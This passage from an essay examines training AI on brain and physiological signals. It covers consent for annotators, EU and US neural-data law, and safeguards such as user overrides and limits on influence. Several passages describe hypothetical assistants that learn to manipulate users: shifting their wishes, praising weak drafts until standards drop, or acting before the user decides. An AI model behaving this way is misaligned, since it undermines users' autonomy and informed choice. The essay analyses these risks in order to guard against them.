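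Intentions are also hard to time. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed man whose brain implant controlled electrical stimulation of his own hand muscles. On average, activity in his motor cortex began 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention to move, with an uncertainty of about 120 milliseconds. When the researchers secretly switched off the stimulation, so that his hand stayed still, he placed his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier. If people's reports of when they formed an intention depend on what happens afterwards, a gap of a few hundred milliseconds between brain activity and awareness is weak evidence that the brain decided first. However, the study tested only one man, who had an unusual amount of training.

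Aflalo and colleagues nevertheless found that the early activity was enough to drive a device before the participant intended to move, and that a suitable decoder brought the device back in line with the participant's awareness. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* (November 2025) describes Nancy Smith, who played simple tunes through an implant after a car crash had paralysed her. The system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play, and it seemed to her that "the keys just automatically hit themselves".

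Synchron, a company that makes brain implants, reports in unpublished work that it can detect an error signal just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. Correcting the error automatically would make the device faster, but the device would then be acting for the user without asking. Tom Oxley, the company's chief executive, raised this problem. Maryam Shanechi, who develops brain models for psychiatric treatment, is more sceptical about reading deeper wishes, because the training data needed are hard to obtain.

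Prediction alone does not take away much agency. A waiter who knows a regular customer's order has not made the choice for them, as long as the customer can still order something else. The danger comes when the waiter serves the meal before the customer speaks, particularly if sending it back is awkward or expensive. A system that predicts a purchase could create the same danger by placing the order before the person has decided to buy.

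Mitelut and colleagues add that feeling in control is a poor test of being in control. On the theories they review, the feeling arises when the result of an action matches what the person expected or intended, so it does not show where the intention came from. Someone who acts on wishes that an assistant has gradually changed will therefore still feel in control. Smith, by contrast, did not feel that the music was her own action, even though it followed her intention. A better test is whether the person can choose differently and get a different result.

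### Giving feedback without knowing it

People can also train a machine without knowing it. In an experiment published by Thorsten Zander and colleagues in 2016, participants watched a cursor jump around a grid with a marked target. A decoder estimated from their EEG whether each jump fitted their expectations, and the software made the directions that got favourable responses more likely. The cursor headed for the target, although the participants did not know they were steering it.

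This was harmless because the position of a cursor matters little to anyone. But the same kind of system could learn which political messages or prices a person reacts to, and someone who does not know about it cannot object or look away. Researchers who withhold information from participants normally have an ethics committee's approval and explain afterwards what they withheld. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, participants gave written consent and learned at the end that the researchers had written the supposed YouTube comments. An explanation at the end would be of little use to users of a commercial chatbot, which might have been learning from them for years by then.

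Paid annotators are in a better position because they know the sensors are on, but they still can't choose what to reveal. Someone who agrees to rate answers about immigration from one to five stars may not want their employer to know how strongly each answer upset them. The employer could also keep the recordings and later decode states that nobody had mentioned when the annotator signed the consent form. Annotators who refuse the headset may lose the work. Those who change their minds can ask the employer to delete their recordings, but deletion doesn't remove what a reward model has already learned from the recordings.

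People can resist some decoders. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on brain implants and AI, mentions a system that reconstructed language from fMRI, which participants could disrupt by thinking of something else. Involuntary reactions, such as annoyance at an answer, are harder to control, so people can make a meaningful choice about recording them only before it starts. To make that choice, they need to know which states the software will decode and whether the readings will only train a later model or will influence the current conversation.

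Ordinary users get little of this information today. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a New York non-profit, analysed the data policies of 30 companies that sell brain-sensing devices to consumers. According to Scientific American, nearly all took complete control of their users' data, and most could use the data as they pleased, including by selling it. Many thousands of people already use such headsets, and Apple patented a design in 2023 for EEG sensors in its earphones. Collecting the kind of mouse and webcam data that Chang and colleagues used doesn't require a headset.

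Encoding models create a different problem, because a company can use their predictions to try to influence viewers it has never recorded. The people whose recordings trained TRIBE v2 could consent only for themselves, not for those viewers.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data on physiological characteristics. Its preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. An EEG decoder used to train AI on a person's satisfaction would therefore probably count as emotion recognition. It is unclear whether a decoder for mental workload, or for whether a person has noticed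 an error, would also count.

Paid annotators are at work, so a developer that decoded their satisfaction in the EU might be breaking the AI Act. This would affect Donoso's main method, even though that method gives a model little incentive to change any particular person. Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people concerned. A companion app that learned from one user's feelings for months would face these lighter rules, although it would have a much stronger incentive to change the user.

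The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. A university could probably run the annotator experiment, but it's less clear when a company's work on a commercial model stops being research. Gherman and Zander cite the ban on emotion inference and write that nobody yet knows how to work safely within such limits.

The other ban, on manipulation, covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies if they materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the ban applies to a technique's effect as well as its aim, it could cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, though the word "purposefully" makes this open to dispute. A system that learned to hide the dangers of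 smoking might fall under the ban. An assistant that praised weak drafts until the user lowered their expectations probably would not, because praise is not subliminal and the harm is small.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity, and advises against non-medical uses for children. It addresses several of the worries about annotators and users more directly than the AI Act does, but it is not binding, so governments have to turn it into law before anyone can enforce it against a company.

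In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Connecticut's rules took effect in July 2026. The definitions differ in ways that matter for training:

- California covers measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems but excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data. Its law gives people a right to limit some uses and does not generally require their consent first.
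- Colorado also covers both parts of the nervous system and requires consent, but only for data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. A developer that wants a reward signal has no need to identify anyone.
- Connecticut requires consent but covers only the central nervous system, so skin conductance falls outside its definition.
- Montana requires consent but excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as the widening of a pupil.

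In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity "and the information derived from it", in the translation quoted in *Superintelligence, Superintimate*. Most laws concentrate on the recording itself. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany told Scientific American that this is not enough, because companies can combine neural data with other data and sell their conclusions about someone's mental health or politics. In September 2025 three US senators introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission review how the law should protect such data.

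The table applies these rules to four ways of training. The entries are readings of the general wording, which courts may interpret differently.

| Training method | EU AI Act | US state laws on neural data |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators wear EEG headsets while a decoder reads their satisfaction | Probably banned, unless the research exemption applies | California's law protects workers; Colorado's and Connecticut's exclude people acting as employees |
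| A chatbot learns from its user's EEG at home | Allowed with notice, as a high-risk use | Covered in part, with the limits listed above |
| A chatbot learns from mouse movements and webcam gaze | The emotion rules apply only if it infers emotions or intentions from biometric data | Generally outside the definitions |
| A company trains a model on predicted brain responses | The emotion rules probably do not apply, because the company uses no biometric data from viewers | Viewers have no protection, because the company never records them |

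None of these laws directly limits how much a system may change the person it learns from. Privacy rules apply to the collection and sale of data, but an assistant could keep every recording on the user's own device and still learn to lower the user's standards. Farahany and colleagues have proposed a legal duty that would cover this case by requiring developers of brain-computer interfaces to act in their users' best interests, as lawyers do for clients and doctors for patients. The proposal fits the problem well, but a court would have to decide what a user's best interests are, and it could not settle that by looking at a higher satisfaction reading.

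### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to let a person's explicit answer override any reading. If the decoder detects pleasure but the user clicks "no", the system counts its response as bad. This restores the veto that people lose when a system learns from involuntary reactions. However, the system can then no longer correct polite or careless answers, which is one of the main reasons for reading internal states. Developers could keep some of this benefit by using a conflicting reading only as a reason to ask again.

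An override works only if the system keeps asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest building in uncertainty about what people want, but they warn that too much makes a system ineffective, especially when it has many possible actions to choose from. Developers could instead require questions at random, whatever the system believes. In the letter example, suppose the assistant asks about 100 letters that received favourable readings:

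| True accuracy of the readings | Unwanted letters the user stops | Net result of asking, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 3 | −16 |
| 78% | About 16 | +108 |

Asking the user questions is a small inconvenience if the decoder is as good as its developers believe, and the benefit is much larger than the inconvenience if it isn't. The answers also help show whether the developers are right, because the user stops about five times as many letters with the weaker decoder. This only works if users answer carefully, and people who see the same question too often tend to click "yes" without reading.

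A second option is to collect signals only from volunteers or paid annotators and finish training before release, as in Donoso's main method. A system trained this way can't learn that a particular user likes short sentences unless the user asks for them. In the EU, this option may also conflict with the ban on emotion inference at work.

Developers could also restrict what leaves the sensor. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, which is mainly about medical implants, proposes decoding signals on the device and sending out only simple commands. In the writing assistant example, the headband would send a satisfaction score and delete the voltages. The company then couldn't search old recordings for other states, but it also couldn't use them to find out why the decoder had failed. The essay also suggests requiring an explicit signal to switch decoding on. This would prevent secret recording,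 though people who know that decoding has started may react differently. Ars Technica's *An inner-speech decoder reveals some mental privacy issues* (2025) reports that Stanford researchers who used implants to decode silent speech built in a protection for private thoughts.

The essay's most specific proposal is to limit commercial devices to brain regions that produce movement and speech, unless the patient consents to broader recording. People use these regions when they are trying to do or say something, whereas regions further forward are also active in private thought. This rule would exclude most of the signals developers want for training on internal states. Donoso's preferred regions include the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, which are of interest because they respond to value and emotion even when the person isn't trying to communicate. The rule would also be hard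 to apply to scalp EEG, since each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from different places.

Limits on influence, like the hard limit in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation, address changes in a person that privacy measures don't. A real system would need to measure how much it had changed the user, for example by comparing their ratings of the same old drafts each month. If the ratings of weak drafts kept rising, the developers could restore an earlier version of the assistant. The same limit would interrupt a teacher who was successfully changing a student's taste, so users would need a way to allow changes they want.

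The last check is to ask people later, when they have seen the consequences. A month after the assistant sent the letter, the user knows whether it got a reply or caused offence, and can judge whether it was worth sending. If these later judgements disagree with the readings, the developers should change the reward. Waiting a month for each judgement slows development, and many users will not answer. The assistant may also have changed the user by then. To detect this, developers could give a random group of users a version that does not learn from their reactions, then ask both groups to judge the same letters. They would have to keep the groups separate for months, and the group with the non-learning version would miss any benefits of personalisation.
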